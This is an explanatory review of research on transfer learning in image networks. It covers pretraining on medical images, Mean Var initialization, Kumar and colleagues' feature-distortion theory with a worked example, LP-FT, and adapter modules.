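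### Retinal scans and small networks

X-rays and retinal photographs differ from ImageNet photographs more than COCO images do, so one would expect features to matter less there. Raghu and colleagues tested this on CheXpert's X-rays and on about 250,000 retinal photographs, which doctors grade for the eye disease diabetic retinopathy. They measured AUC, the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen diseased image higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

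On the retinal scans, a ResNet-50 reached 96.4% from random weights and 96.7% from ImageNet weights. Inception-v3, another large network, reached 96.6% and 96.7%. Raghu and colleagues also designed four small networks with only four or five convolutional layers. The smallest has about 1.1 million weights, against 23.6 million in the ResNet-50, and it reached 95.8% with or without pretraining. It was much worse than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet, so ImageNet accuracy was a poor guide to performance on the retinal scans.

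The X-ray results are more mixed than the summary "transfer does not help significantly" suggests. For oedema (fluid in the lungs), pretraining raised the AUC of three of the four small networks by 2.9 to 4.9 points, more than the variation between runs. For consolidation (material filling part of the lung), pretraining lowered the AUC of three of the four by 1 to 2 points.

With only 5,000 retinal scans, pretraining raised the ResNet-50 from 92.2% to 94.6%. Two of the small networks reached 93.6% without pretraining and gained at most 0.3 points from it. Raghu and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly helps large networks that have too little data. A doctor with a few thousand scans could get most of that benefit by choosing a smaller network instead.

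### Weight statistics without features

To find out whether the pretrained weights helped for reasons unrelated to features, Raghu and colleagues copied their statistics and nothing else. For each layer they calculated the mean $\tilde\mu$ and variance $\tilde\sigma^2$ of the pretrained weights, then drew every new weight independently from a normal distribution with those values:

$$w \sim \mathcal{N}(\tilde\mu, \tilde\sigma^2).$$

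They call this the Mean Var initialization. For example, a filter whose three rows are each −1, 0, 1 detects vertical edges. Its weights have mean 0 and variance 2/3. Nine random numbers drawn with the same mean and variance will be about as large, but they will almost never form the same pattern of columns, so the new filter doesn't detect vertical edges.

A ResNet-50 with these weights learned faster than one with ordinary random weights on retinal scans and on four of the five chest diseases. The effect was weaker in small networks. The table gives final AUC on the retinal scans. Its last column gives the fraction of the gain from pretraining that the statistics alone provide.

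| Training images | Random | Mean Var | Pretrained | Gain without features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 93.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 73% |
| 50,000 | 95.3 | 95.5 | 95.7 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 95.9 | 95.8 | 96.0 | none |

At 10,000 images, the full gain is 1.5 points (94.8 − 93.3). Mean Var provides 1.1 points (94.4 − 93.3), or 73% of that gain, without any pretrained feature. This is the best single result for the better-start view, but it is fragile because Raghu and colleagues don't report the spread between runs for these figures, and at the larger sizes the differences are too small for the percentages to mean much.

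They also shuffled the pretrained weights, which keeps every value but destroys the filters. Training was about as fast as with Mean Var. The mean and variance therefore capture nearly everything useful in the distribution of the weights, and the extra speed of a fully pretrained network must come from how its weights are arranged, which includes its features.

Raghu and colleagues attribute the benefit of Mean Var to better scaling but don't identify the mechanism. In a network with batch normalization, the overall size of a layer's weights has little effect on the layer's output, but it does affect how much a training step of a given length changes the weights relative to their size. Copying the statistics may therefore work much like choosing a better learning rate, which controls the length of the steps. Even if this explanation is wrong, weight statistics are a plausible cause of the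 faster training on shuffled images. Training a Mean Var network on such images would test this directly.

### Edge detectors written by formula

Raghu and colleagues next asked which of the pretrained layers speed up training. In an experiment they call weight transfusion, they copied ImageNet weights into progressively more layers of a ResNet-50, starting from the lowest, and gave the rest random weights. They trained the whole network on retinal scans each time and counted the steps it took to reach 91% AUC. Copying the first convolution sped up training more than any later addition, even though each later addition copied several layers. Copying the upper layers added little.

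Many of the filters in that first convolution resemble Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that fade towards the edges and respond to lines at a particular angle. A short formula can generate them. Raghu and colleagues filled the first layer with these synthetic filters, initialized the other layers randomly, and found the same speedup as with the pretrained first layer.

This part of the benefit therefore doesn't require ImageNet, but it may still require edge detectors, since a Gabor filter is a feature even when it hasn't been trained. Raghu and colleagues also scaled the synthetic filters to match the size of the learned ones, so the test doesn't fully separate the effect of features from that of weight statistics.

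Their comparisons of activations raise a more serious difficulty for the reuse view. The first layer of a fine-tuned ResNet-50 stays close to its pretrained state, but this is not enough to show reuse, because the first layer also changes little when a ResNet-50 starts from random weights and has no pretrained features to reuse. The lowest layers of a large network may not need to change much. Fine-tuning one of the small networks, by contrast, erased some of its pretrained Gabor filters. Raghu and colleagues therefore counted only the similarity beyond what a random start produces, and found it mainly in the lowest two stages. They used CCA, whose weaknesses make the exact scores doubtful, but the transfusion experiment supports the same conclusion without it.

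In a further test, they kept the pretrained weights in the lower half of the ResNet-50, halved the number of channels in the upper half, and started that part from random weights. The slimmer network learned as fast and performed as well as the fully pretrained one.

### Five kinds of medical image

Matsoukas, Haslum and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, object that these experiments covered an unusual case, convolutional networks with very large datasets that look little like ImageNet. They repeated the comparison on five datasets:

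- APTOS2019, with 3,662 retinal scans
- DDSM, with 10,239 mammograms
- ISIC 2019, with 25,331 photographs of skin
- CheXpert, with 224,316 chest X-rays
- PatchCamelyon, with 327,680 microscope images of lymph nodes

They used two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, and two transformers, DeiT-S and Swin-T. DeiT-S is a plain vision transformer. Swin-T limits attention to small windows, which gives it some of a convolutional network's built-in assumptions about images, such as that nearby pixels are related. All four have between 22 and 29 million weights. Each started from random weights, from weight statistics alone (the Mean Var method) or from the full pretrained weights. The table shows six of the twenty combinations. Scores run up to 1, but the measure differs between datasets, so scores should be compared only within a row.

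| Network and dataset | Random | Statistics only | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-S, ISIC | 0.576 | 0.607 | 0.824 |
| ResNet-50, ISIC | 0.664 | 0.635 | 0.795 |
| ResNet-50, APTOS2019 | 0.845 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| DeiT-S, CheXpert | 0.740 | 0.734 | 0.792 |
| ResNet-50, CheXpert | 0.796 | 0.794 | 0.800 |
| ResNet-50, PatchCamelyon | 0.948 | 0.959 | 0.960 |

For DeiT-S on skin photographs, pretraining adds 0.248. The statistics provide 0.031 of that, or one eighth, and the rest requires the actual pretrained weights. For ResNet-50 on chest X-rays, pretraining adds only 0.004, so there is little benefit to explain.

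Matsoukas and colleagues accept that in cases like the latter, the small gain comes largely from weight statistics. Their results support this for ResNet-50 on PatchCamelyon, where the statistics account for 0.011 of the 0.012 gain. On CheXpert, however, the statistics slightly lowered the scores of both convolutional networks, so Matsoukas and colleagues concede too much to the better-start view.

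The results on retinal scans conflict more directly. Raghu and colleagues found that copied statistics gave a ResNet-50 73% of the gain from pretraining at 10,000 scans. Matsoukas and colleagues found that they gave the same network only 7% of the gain (0.003 of 0.043) on APTOS2019, a smaller collection of the same kind of image. The two experiments differ in their measures and in the grading task, but a difference in tuning may matter more. Matsoukas and colleagues searched for a good learning rate and settled on one three times as high for random weights as for the other initializations, whereas Raghu and colleagues used standard settings throughout. If copied statistics work like a better learning rate, they would add little to a random start that is already well tuned.

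To see which layers mattered, Matsoukas and colleagues copied full weights into the lower part of each network and only the weights' statistics into the rest. On small datasets, the convolutional networks improved steadily as more layers received full weights, so layers throughout the network held useful features. On large datasets, the full weights hardly helped at any depth. DeiT-S improved sharply when its first few blocks received full weights, but little when later blocks did too. Its pretrained early layers attend to both nearby and distant patches. Without those pretrained weights, the network attended mostly to distant patches, even after training on the larger medical datasets.

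### Data, distance and architecture in later tests

The amount of data has the clearest effect. *Do Newer Lightweight CNNs Perform Better Under Resource Constraints?* (2026) compares ImageNet and random starting weights in EfficientNet-B0, a small convolutional network. After 20 passes through the training data, the pretrained network led by 5.4 points on CIFAR-10 and 14.9 on CIFAR-100, which divides the same number of pictures among ten times as many classes. Training the randomly initialized network for 100 passes reduced these leads to 3.3 and 10.1 points. On Tiny ImageNet the lead was still 17.5 points, but that dataset is a selection of small ImageNet pictures, so the pretrained network had a large advantage. The longer training didn't close these gaps, although 100 passes may be too few.

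The effect of distance between the pretraining and target images is harder to isolate. In the experiments of Matsoukas and colleagues, the two datasets least like ImageNet are also the largest, so either property could explain why pretraining helped less there. *Benchmarking transferability of SSL pretraining to same and different modality segmentation tasks* (2026) offers some evidence on distance. After fine-tuning to outline tumours and organs, networks generally kept much of their low-level and mid-level features on CT scans, but changed at most layers on MRI scans. Closer pretraining images aren't always better. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty* (2026), networks pretrained on ImageNet identified wild animals more accurately than networks pretrained on Snapshot Serengeti, a collection of similar wildlife pictures. Pretraining on both shortened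 fine-tuning but didn't improve accuracy over ImageNet alone, so adding the wildlife pictures gave only a better start.

A network with fewer built-in assumptions about images should depend more on pretrained features, and the large gains for DeiT-S support this. *Pretraining and Distillation Matter More Than Architecture Family for Label-Free Single-Cell Classification* (2026) found less of a difference between convolutional networks and vision transformers on images of single cells. Pretraining raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 88.0% to 91.4%, even though the randomly initialized network was trained on a longer schedule. A vision transformer showed the same pattern, and without pretraining the two networks performed almost equally well.

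A better network design can replace much of the benefit of pretraining. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, tested networks on nine satellite image datasets. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained from scratch averaged 73.8, and the best pretrained model averaged 78.8. When an automated search adjusted the size and spacing of a convolutional network's filters for each task, training from scratch reached 77.9. With a fifth of the data, only one of the pretrained models beat this method. Better starting weights can help too. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* (2026) reports that a vision transformer was more accurate when a formula that uses no pretrained features set the starting weights of its attention layers than when it started from the default random weights.

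Pretraining may help even when fine-tuning greatly changes a network's activations. Zu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained Models Succeed in Medical Imaging with Representation Similarity Degradation*, fine-tuned three pretrained vision transformers on small medical datasets. On skin photographs, the fine-tuned networks' CKA similarity to their pretrained versions generally fell below 0.45. Yet fine-tuning usually gave much better results than training from scratch. These results are consistent with pretraining providing a better start from which the network learns new features, although similarity can also be low when the network still relies mostly on a few old features. The accuracy gains are less certain because every network trained for only 20 passes through the data, which puts a random start at a disadvantage. On chest X-rays, two of the three pretrained networks did worse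 than the one trained from scratch.

The better-start view is therefore most convincing for convolutional networks with at least tens of thousands of labelled images, enough training time, and a task that ImageNet's labels don't prepare them for. With a few thousand images, or with a plain vision transformer even on the largest medical datasets, pretrained weights usually give accuracy that neither longer training nor copying only the weights' statistics can match. This supports feature reuse, particularly in the lower layers, but doesn't show how much fine-tuning changes those features.

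## The case that full fine-tuning distorts pretrained features

Pretrained weights usually help when data is scarce, but full fine-tuning may not make the best use of them. Linear probing is a useful comparison because it leaves the pretrained features unchanged. If fine-tuning always improved those features, it should do at least as well as linear probing wherever there is enough data. Kumar and colleagues found that fine-tuning usually does better on in-distribution tests but worse on out-of-distribution tests, in three cases by more than 15 points.

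They explain the OOD loss by feature distortion. Fine-tuning changes the features of inputs like the training data more than those of other inputs. The head fits the changed features, and then makes mistakes on the other inputs. This mismatch causes the harm, since a head could adjust to features that changed in the same way for every input. Merchant and colleagues had already seen a similar pattern in BERT, where fine-tuning changed the activations less for sentences from other sources.

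### Directions missing from the training data

Kumar and colleagues prove that distortion occurs in a very simple network,

$$f(x) = v^\top B x.$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ input numbers, $B$ is a matrix that turns them into $k$ features, and $v$ is a head with one weight per feature. The network can only compute weighted sums of its inputs, but its training is still hard to analyze because $v$ and $B$ multiply each other. If the rows of $X$ are the training inputs and $Y$ lists their targets, the squared loss is

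$$\hat L(v,B) = \|XB^\top v - Y\|^2,$$

and its gradient with respect to $B$ is

$$\nabla_B \hat L = 2v\,(XB^\top v - Y)^\top X.$$

Fine-tuning moves $B$ against this gradient. If an input $u$ is orthogonal to every training input, then $Xu = 0$. The last factor in the gradient is $X$, so multiplying the gradient by $u$ also gives zero. The features of $u$, which are $Bu$, therefore stay exactly as pretraining left them, however long training lasts. Features do change for inputs in the span of the training data, meaning weighted sums of the training inputs. Most inputs are partly inside the span and partly outside it, and fine-tuning changes only the features of the inside part, even though the same head has to work for both parts.

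The theory is meant for cases where, for example, inputs have 10,000 dimensions, the network computes 100 features, and the training data spans 5,000 directions. That data is more than enough to determine the 100 weights of a head on frozen features, but it doesn't determine what the whole network should do in the other 5,000 directions.

### An example with one training input

Suppose a model computes one feature from two input numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$. Pretraining has found the perfect feature, $B_0 = (0.6, 0.8)$, and the true head is 1, so the right answer for any input is $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$. The only training input is (1, 0), with target 0.6.

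Linear probing keeps $B_0$ and needs $0.6v = 0.6$, so it finds $v = 1$ and is right for every input.

Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ changes both $v$ and the first entry of $B$, here called $b$. It can't change the second entry, because (0, 1) is orthogonal to the training input. With very small training steps,

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = 2(0.6 - vb)\,b, \qquad \frac{db}{dt} = 2(0.6 - vb)\,v.$$

Multiplying the first equation by $v$ and the second by $b$ makes their right-hand sides equal. So $v^2$ and $b^2$ grow at the same rate, and $v^2 - b^2$ keeps its starting value of −0.36. Training ends when $vb = 0.6$. Combining the two conditions gives $v^2(v^2 + 0.36) = 0.36$, so $v$ is about 0.668 and $b$ about 0.898.

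| | $v$ | $B$ | Output for (1, 0) | Output for (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Linear probing | 1 | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.668 | (0.898, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.53 |

Both methods fit the training data perfectly. But in fine-tuning, the feature grew along with the head, so the model fit the target before the head reached 1. For the input (0, 1), the feature didn't grow, so the small head gives an answer a third too low.

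This kind of error can also change a classification. Suppose positive outputs mean "cat" and negative outputs mean "dog". For the input (−1, 1), the true output is 0.2, but the fine-tuned network gives −0.07.

Stopping earlier doesn't help. The output for (0, 1) is always $0.8v$, and $v$ rises steadily from 0 to 0.668, so the final answer is the best one fine-tuning gives. To reach $v = 1$, fine-tuning would have to raise $b$ to 1.17, and then the output for the training input would be 1.17 instead of 0.6.

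### What the theorem guarantees

With many features, the quantity that stays constant is the matrix $vv^\top - BB^\top$, and the argument is much the same. To be right outside the training span, where the features are fixed, the head must come close to the true head. A randomly initialized head has to move far to get there, and this forces the features inside the span to move too, which makes the network wrong on inputs like the training data. Kumar and colleagues turn this dilemma into a lower bound on the expected squared OOD error, $L_{\text{ood}}$:

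$$\sqrt{L_{\text{ood}}} \ \ge\ \sqrt{\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)}\left(\frac{\cos\theta_{\max}(R_0,S^\perp)}{\sqrt{k}}\cdot\frac{\min(\varphi,\ \varphi^2/\|w_\star\|)}{(1+\|w_\star\|)^2} - \epsilon\right).$$

- $\varphi$ comes from the head alignment error, $\varphi^2 = |(v_0^\top v_\star)^2 - (v_\star^\top v_\star)^2|$, which compares the starting head $v_0$ with the true head $v_\star$. A larger error means that the head has further to go.
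- $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest angle between $R_0$, the input directions that the pretrained features respond to, and $S^\perp$, the directions missing from the training data. Its cosine is zero if some feature responds only to directions inside the training span, and the theorem then guarantees nothing.
- $\epsilon$ is the feature error, the distance between the pretrained features and the ideal ones after the best possible rotation.
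- $\sigma_{\min}(\Sigma)$ measures how strongly the OOD inputs are present in the direction where they are weakest, and $w_\star = B_\star^\top v_\star$ holds the true weights on the inputs.

The minus sign before $\epsilon$ is there only because errors from pretraining and fine-tuning might cancel, which Kumar and colleagues consider unlikely. It does not mean that worse pretrained features make fine-tuning safer.

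In the example, the cosine is 0.8 and $\varphi$ and $\|w_\star\|$ are both 1. If the OOD inputs are equally strong in both directions, with $\Sigma$ the identity matrix, the formula gives a minimum error of 0.2, and the actual error is 0.27. The bound isn't always this close. Because the alignment error ignores sign, a head that starts at −1 counts as perfectly aligned, and the bound is zero. But fine-tuning from there ends at $v = -1$ and $B = (-0.6, 0.8)$, which gives an output of −0.8 for (0, 1).

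The bound holds at every moment of training, so early stopping can't avoid it. The proof assumes infinitely small steps, so lowering a learning rate shared by both layers can't avoid it either. The bound doesn't depend on where the test inputs come from, as long as they include directions missing from the training data. In-distribution test inputs can include such directions too if there are very few training examples. Kumar and colleagues cite an earlier comparison on 11 datasets in which linear probing sometimes did better with very little data, but with more than 30 examples per class, fine-tuning did better on all 11.

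The theory also shows that as the pretrained features approach the ideal ones, the OOD loss of linear probing becomes negligible compared with that of fine-tuning. When the features are imperfect, fine-tuning does better on ID tests because it can change them to fit, while linear probing can't. So the theory predicts a trade-off between ID and OOD performance whenever the pretrained features are good but not perfect and the OOD inputs are very different from the training data.

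### Ten distribution shifts

Kumar and colleagues tested this prediction on real networks with six sets of training images and ten OOD test sets. In Living-17, the task is to recognize 17 groups of animals. The training images of bears show black bears and sloth bears, while the OOD images show brown bears and polar bears. Entity-30 is built the same way, with broader categories such as fruit and insects. For DomainNet, they trained on sketches and tested on photographs, clipart and paintings. For FMoW, they trained on satellite images of North America and tested on images of Africa and Europe.

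They used CLIP for DomainNet and ImageNet, and a ResNet-50 pretrained on unlabelled satellite images for FMoW. For the other datasets, they used a ResNet-50 pretrained with MoCo-v2 on unlabelled ImageNet photographs. They chose the training settings by ID accuracy alone. The table gives OOD accuracy in percent.

| Training data | OOD test | Full fine-tuning | Linear probing | LP-FT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
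| CIFAR-10 | STL | 82.4 | 85.1 | 90.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.1 | 92.3 | 82.7 | 93.5 |
| Entity-30 | other subtypes | 60.7 | 63.2 | 62.3 |
| Living-17 | other subtypes | 77.8 | 82.2 | 82.6 |
| DomainNet sketches | other styles | 55.5 | 79.7 | 80.7 |
| FMoW, North America | Africa and Europe | 32.0 | 36.6 | 36.8 |
| ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | 71.5 | 69.7 | 71.6 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-R | 52.4 | 70.6 | 72.9 |
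| ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | 40.5 | 46.4 | 48.4 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-A | 27.8 | 45.7 | 49.1 |
| Average | | 59.3 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

On in-distribution tests, fine-tuning averaged 85.1, linear probing 82.9 and LP-FT 85.7. Compared with linear probing, fine-tuning scored about 2 points higher on these tests and about 7 points lower on out-of-distribution tests.

The 7-point average comes mostly from three test sets. The differences across all ten add up to 69 points, and DomainNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-A account for 60 of them. The median difference, 4.5 points, is a better guide to the typical loss from fine-tuning. All three large losses are in networks that started from CLIP, which was trained on captioned pictures of many kinds, including photographs and sketches. This fits the theory, since distorting features does the most harm when they are already good for the OOD images.

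DomainNet is a poor example of the trade-off because fine-tuning also did worse than linear probing on new sketches, with 84.5% accuracy against 89.4%. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the training set of about 20,000 images was too small. But that is about 500 images per class, and fine-tuning scored more than 7 points higher than linear probing on the ID test for FMoW, which has a training set of about the same size. Something else probably went wrong in the DomainNet runs, so distortion probably doesn't explain the entire 24-point OOD loss.

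To test the prediction about early stopping, they chose the stopping point and settings for both methods by OOD accuracy, which gave both an unfair advantage. Fine-tuning's average OOD accuracy rose to 61.3%, still well below linear probing's 67.1%. The exception was FMoW, where fine-tuning rose from 32.0% to 40.2% and overtook linear probing at 37.1%. Early stopping can therefore help when the pretrained features are mediocre. They may have been mediocre for FMoW's satellite images, since no method classified more than 57% of the ID images correctly.

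### When fine-tuning wins

Fine-tuning did better than linear probing on two of the ten OOD tests, CIFAR-10.1 (by 9.6 points) and ImageNetV2. Both consist of new images collected in nearly the same way as the originals, so they contain few directions that the training data lacks. The theory predicts this result, and the result is strong evidence against the simpler idea that changing pretrained features always harms generalization.

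The other condition is that the pretrained features are good. Kumar and colleagues repeated the Living-17 experiment with MoCo-v1, an older version of the pretraining method whose features gave 10 points lower accuracy on ImageNet. Fine-tuning was then more accurate than linear probing both ID (96% against 92%) and OOD (71% against 66%).

A change to the worked example shows why. Suppose the true weights are still (0.6, 0.8) but pretraining has found (0.3, 0.954). Linear probing needs $v = 2$ to fit the training input, so its output for (0, 1) is 1.91 instead of the correct 0.8. Fine-tuning changes the feature too, raising its first entry from 0.3 to 0.80, and its output for (0, 1) is 0.71. However, bad features don't always favour fine-tuning. If pretraining finds (0.8, 0.6), linear probing is closer to the correct output for (0, 1), giving 0.45 where fine-tuning gives 0.36.

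Kumar and colleagues expect the OOD gap to grow as pretrained features improve, but their results on Living-17 only partly support this. The table compares four pretrained networks, using the OOD accuracy of linear probing as a rough measure of feature quality.

| Pretrained network | Linear probing | Full fine-tuning | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo-v1, ResNet-50 | 66 | 71 | −5 |
| CLIP, ResNet-50 | 78.6 | 67.3 | 11.3 |
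| MoCo-v2, ResNet-50 | 82.2 | 77.8 | 4.4 |
| CLIP, vision transformer | 87.6 | 81.5 | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning does work better with the worst features, but among the other three the gap doesn't grow with feature quality. The pretraining method also seems to matter.

More recent work on brain recordings also found that the effect of full fine-tuning depends on the pretrained network. *EEG Foundation Models Need Channel Adaptation, but Fixed Channel Mappings Often Suffice* (2026) compares full fine-tuning with a frozen network in 109 conditions, and fine-tuning did worse in 28 of them. Fine-tuning lowered the accuracy of one network, EEGPT, in 19 of 24 conditions, by 5.1 points on average over all 24, but raised the accuracy of another, CBraMod, in 19 of 25, by 5.9 points on average. The paper attributes the losses to feature distortion, which is plausible for small datasets, but ordinary overfitting,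 in which a network fits accidents of a small training set, could also explain them.

### Training the head first

If a random head causes the distortion, starting from a better head should reduce it. In the worked example, linear probing finds $v = 1$, which leaves no training error, so fine-tuning from there changes nothing and the network stays correct on every input. LP-FT uses the same two steps, linear probing and then fine-tuning. Other researchers had already used it or close variants to improve ID accuracy, for example in ULMFiT, a 2018 method for fine-tuning text classifiers. Kumar and colleagues were the first to propose it as a way to make fine-tuned networks more accurate on OOD inputs.

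Kumar and colleagues' proof covers only perfect pretrained features, where linear probing alone already has no OOD error. In a later talk, they call this analysis "very toy". The case for LP-FT therefore depends on the experiments. LP-FT beat full fine-tuning on all ten OOD tests and linear probing on nine. They describe it as the best method on all ten, but linear probing was ahead on Entity-30 by less than the uncertainty in the scores. On ID tests, LP-FT did at least as well as full fine-tuning except on the satellite images, where it scored 51.8 and full fine-tuning scored 56.5.

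Better ID accuracy doesn't explain LP-FT's OOD gains. For CIFAR-10, Kumar and colleagues compared LP-FT and full fine-tuning at points in training where both had 97.2% ID accuracy. On STL, LP-FT scored 90.2% and fine-tuning 81.8%.

They also tried other ways to protect the features on Living-17, where fine-tuning scored 77.7% OOD in this set of runs. Making the head learn ten times as fast as the rest of the network raised this to 80.4%. This is good evidence for the proposed mechanism, because the features need to change less when the head learns quickly. A penalty for moving the weights away from their pretrained values gave 80.0%, and LP-FT gave 82.6%.

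On ImageNet, the second stage of LP-FT used learning rates ten times lower than ordinary fine-tuning did, and lower learning rates also keep features closer to their pretrained state. Kumar and colleagues report that the results were not very sensitive to the learning rate, but some of LP-FT's advantage on ImageNet may still come from the lower rates.

### How far the features moved

The most direct test of the theory is to measure how much fine-tuning changes the features. Kumar and colleagues calculated the distance between each test image's final-layer activations before and after fine-tuning. On Living-17, the average distance after full fine-tuning was 0.0188 for ID images and 0.0167 for OOD images. With LP-FT, it was about 0.001 for both.

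The table gives the distances under full fine-tuning for four datasets. The last column shows linear probing's lead, in points, on the OOD test.

| Dataset | ID distance | OOD distance | OOD as share of ID | Lead of linear probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DomainNet | 2.08 | 1.60 | 77% | 24.2 |
| Entity-30 | 0.0305 | 0.0260 | 85% | 2.5 |
| Living-17 | 0.0188 | 0.0167 | 89% | 4.4 |
| FMoW | 0.0487 | 0.0562 | 115% | 4.6 |

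In the theory, features outside the training span don't move at all, but in the real networks OOD features moved at least three quarters as far as ID features, and on FMoW they moved further. Some movement is expected, because an OOD image of a polar bear, for example, shares fur, legs and a background with the training animals. The theory doesn't predict how much, though, so nearly any gap in the right direction would have been consistent with it. The difference on Living-17 is far larger than the measurement error, but it is weak evidence that distortion caused the loss of accuracy.

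The distances also don't show which direction the features moved. The head can adjust to a shift of any size if the features of all bears move the same way, but not if ID and OOD bears move the same distance in different directions. Apart from DomainNet, a larger gap between ID and OOD movement wasn't associated with a larger loss of accuracy.

The comparison with LP-FT is more convincing because it changes the supposed cause. A better starting head reduced feature movement by a factor ranging from about 9 (FMoW) to 1,000 (DomainNet), and OOD accuracy rose on all of these datasets. Less feature movement therefore goes with better OOD accuracy, but the comparison doesn't show that the harm comes from the difference between ID and OOD movement, as the theory specifically claims.

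A better test is whether the fine-tuned features still work for the pretraining task. Boursier and Flammarion (2026), in *Two-Timescale Fine-tuning Provably Learns New Features for Two-Layer ReLU Networks*, run this test in simulations. They fine-tune a network, fit a new head for the pretraining task on the changed features, and measure the remaining error. Because refitting removes any error that comes only from a mismatched head, the remaining error reflects damage to the features, which was substantial after full fine-tuning.

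### Linear features, good pretraining and a random head

The proof assumes a linear network. In a real image network, the same filters process every picture, so training on sketches also changes how the network responds to photographs. Features that never change are therefore a result of the linear assumption. Kumar and colleagues list deep non-linear networks and classification as open problems.

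Boursier and Flammarion extended the theory to a network with one non-linear layer and dropped the assumption that pretraining has already found every useful feature. In their simulations, the network started with 20 correct features and had to learn one more from 4,000 examples. Fine-tuning damaged the old features in this setting too, and LP-FT only delayed the damage. Linear probing can't find the right head because it uses the old features to make up for the missing one, so the head has to change again during fine-tuning. The success of LP-FT in the 2022 theory thus depends heavily on good pretraining.

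Kumar and colleagues also assume that the pretrained features are "good" in the sense that they suit both the ID and the OOD inputs, which is likely if pretraining included both. This was the case for Living-17, because the unlabelled ImageNet photographs used in pretraining included brown bears and polar bears, so the OOD images were new only to the fine-tuning stage. The experiments therefore show that fine-tuning can damage features the network had already learned, but they provide much less evidence about inputs that were also new to pretraining.

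Researchers usually start fine-tuning from a random head out of habit. CLIP can classify images by comparing them with written class names, and Kumar and colleagues suggest using this classifier as the starting head. They also note that linear probing works less well for text, so a linear-probed head may be a worse starting point for text tasks.

The proof also makes a less obvious assumption, that the rows of $B_0$ have length 1. Suppose that in the worked example the feature is ten times larger, (6, 8), and the true head is 0.1, so that the right answers stay the same. Fine-tuning from $v = 0$ then gives 0.7999 for (0, 1), where the right answer is 0.8. The feature hardly changes because the head now has to grow only from 0 to 0.1. Whether a random head causes serious distortion therefore depends on the size of the features relative to the head that the task requires.

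Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026) study this kind of dependence in another simple network in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*. They find that the size of the initial weights, and how it varies across layers, determines whether fine-tuning keeps the pretrained features fixed, refines them or doesn't use them. Smaller initial weights in the earlier layers let a network both reuse and refine its features. Their theory covers accuracy on the fine-tuning task, so it doesn't predict when OOD accuracy will fall, but it makes distortion seem a less inevitable result of training every weight.

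### Distorted features are still useful

Full fine-tuning can distort pretrained features and still reuse them. On Living-17, a network trained from scratch classified 58.2% of the OOD images correctly, even though it trained for at least 15 times as long as the fine-tuned one. Full fine-tuning reached 77.8% and linear probing 82.2%. By this measure, pretraining added 24 points with linear probing, and full fine-tuning lost 4.4 of them, a little under a fifth. It probably would not have kept so much of the benefit if it had discarded the pretrained features.

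The worked example is harder to explain as reweighting. Fine-tuning turned the feature $0.6x_1 + 0.8x_2$ into roughly $0.9x_1 + 0.8x_2$, and rescaling the old feature would not produce the new one.

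## The case that a frozen network with small added modules is enough

Full fine-tuning distorts features by changing the pretrained weights. An alternative is to freeze those weights and train only small modules, called adapters, placed between them. Their inventors mainly wanted to save storage, since ten tasks can then share one large network. But adapters are also the basis for the boldest argument for feature reuse, which is that if the old weights never change and the network still learns the new task, the old features must be enough to solve it.

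### Mixing the channels of a frozen ResNet

Rebuffi, Bilen and Vedaldi (2017), in *Learning multiple visual domains with residual adapters*, added an adapter after each convolution in a 28-layer ResNet. The adapter computes

$$g(x;\alpha) = x + \alpha * x,$$

where $x$ holds the activations and $\alpha$ is a set of 1 × 1 filters. Each of these filters takes a weighted sum of the channels at a single position in the image, so the adapter can't detect a new spatial pattern by itself. It only mixes the outputs of the frozen filters, which has the same effect as replacing each frozen filter with a weighted sum of the old ones. For example, adding a filter for vertical edges to one for horizontal edges gives a filter for diagonal edges.

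If every entry of $\alpha$ is zero, the adapter returns $x$ unchanged. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, therefore pulls the network back towards its original behaviour. A 3 × 3 convolution with 256 channels in and out has 589,824 weights, and its adapter has 65,536, a ninth as many. Each new task adds about 11% to the size of the network.

Rebuffi and colleagues pretrained the network on ImageNet with the adapters already in place, then froze everything except the adapters and the batch normalization. They tested it on ImageNet and nine other datasets, including aircraft, flowers, traffic signs and house numbers. Their "decathlon" score gives up to 1,000 points per dataset and rewards methods that do well on all of them. It is scaled so that full fine-tuning scores 250 on each.

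| Method | New weights per task, without the head | Mean accuracy | Decathlon score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen network, new head | none | 54.3 | 544 |
| Batch normalization only | under 0.1% | 71.8 | 1,363 |
| Adapters | 11% | 73.9 | 2,118 |
| Adapters, tuned weight decay | 11% | 76.9 | 2,621 |
| Full fine-tuning | 100% | 76.5 | 2,500 |
| Training from scratch | 100% | 70.3 | 1,625 |

Adapters beat full fine-tuning only when weight decay was chosen separately for each dataset. On the flowers dataset, this choice raised the adapters' accuracy from 66.2% to 81.7%. Rebuffi and colleagues describe no such tuning for full fine-tuning, so the fairer overall comparison is between adapters without it, at 73.9%, and full fine-tuning, at 76.5%.

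On the house numbers, a linear head on the frozen ImageNet network classified only 43.5% of the digits correctly. Rescaling and shifting the channels through batch normalization raised this to about 94%, and adapters reached 96.1%, close to the 96.6% of full fine-tuning. Either the frozen network already encoded digits in a form that a linear head couldn't read, or the modules helped build new features.

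### Bottleneck adapters in BERT

*Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues, 2019) describes an adapter for BERT that first maps each token's activations to a much shorter vector. For a token whose activations form a vector $h$ of length $d$, the adapter works as follows.

1. Multiply $h$ by a matrix $W_{\text{down}}$ and add a bias, which gives $m$ numbers.
2. Apply a non-linear function $\sigma$ to each of them.
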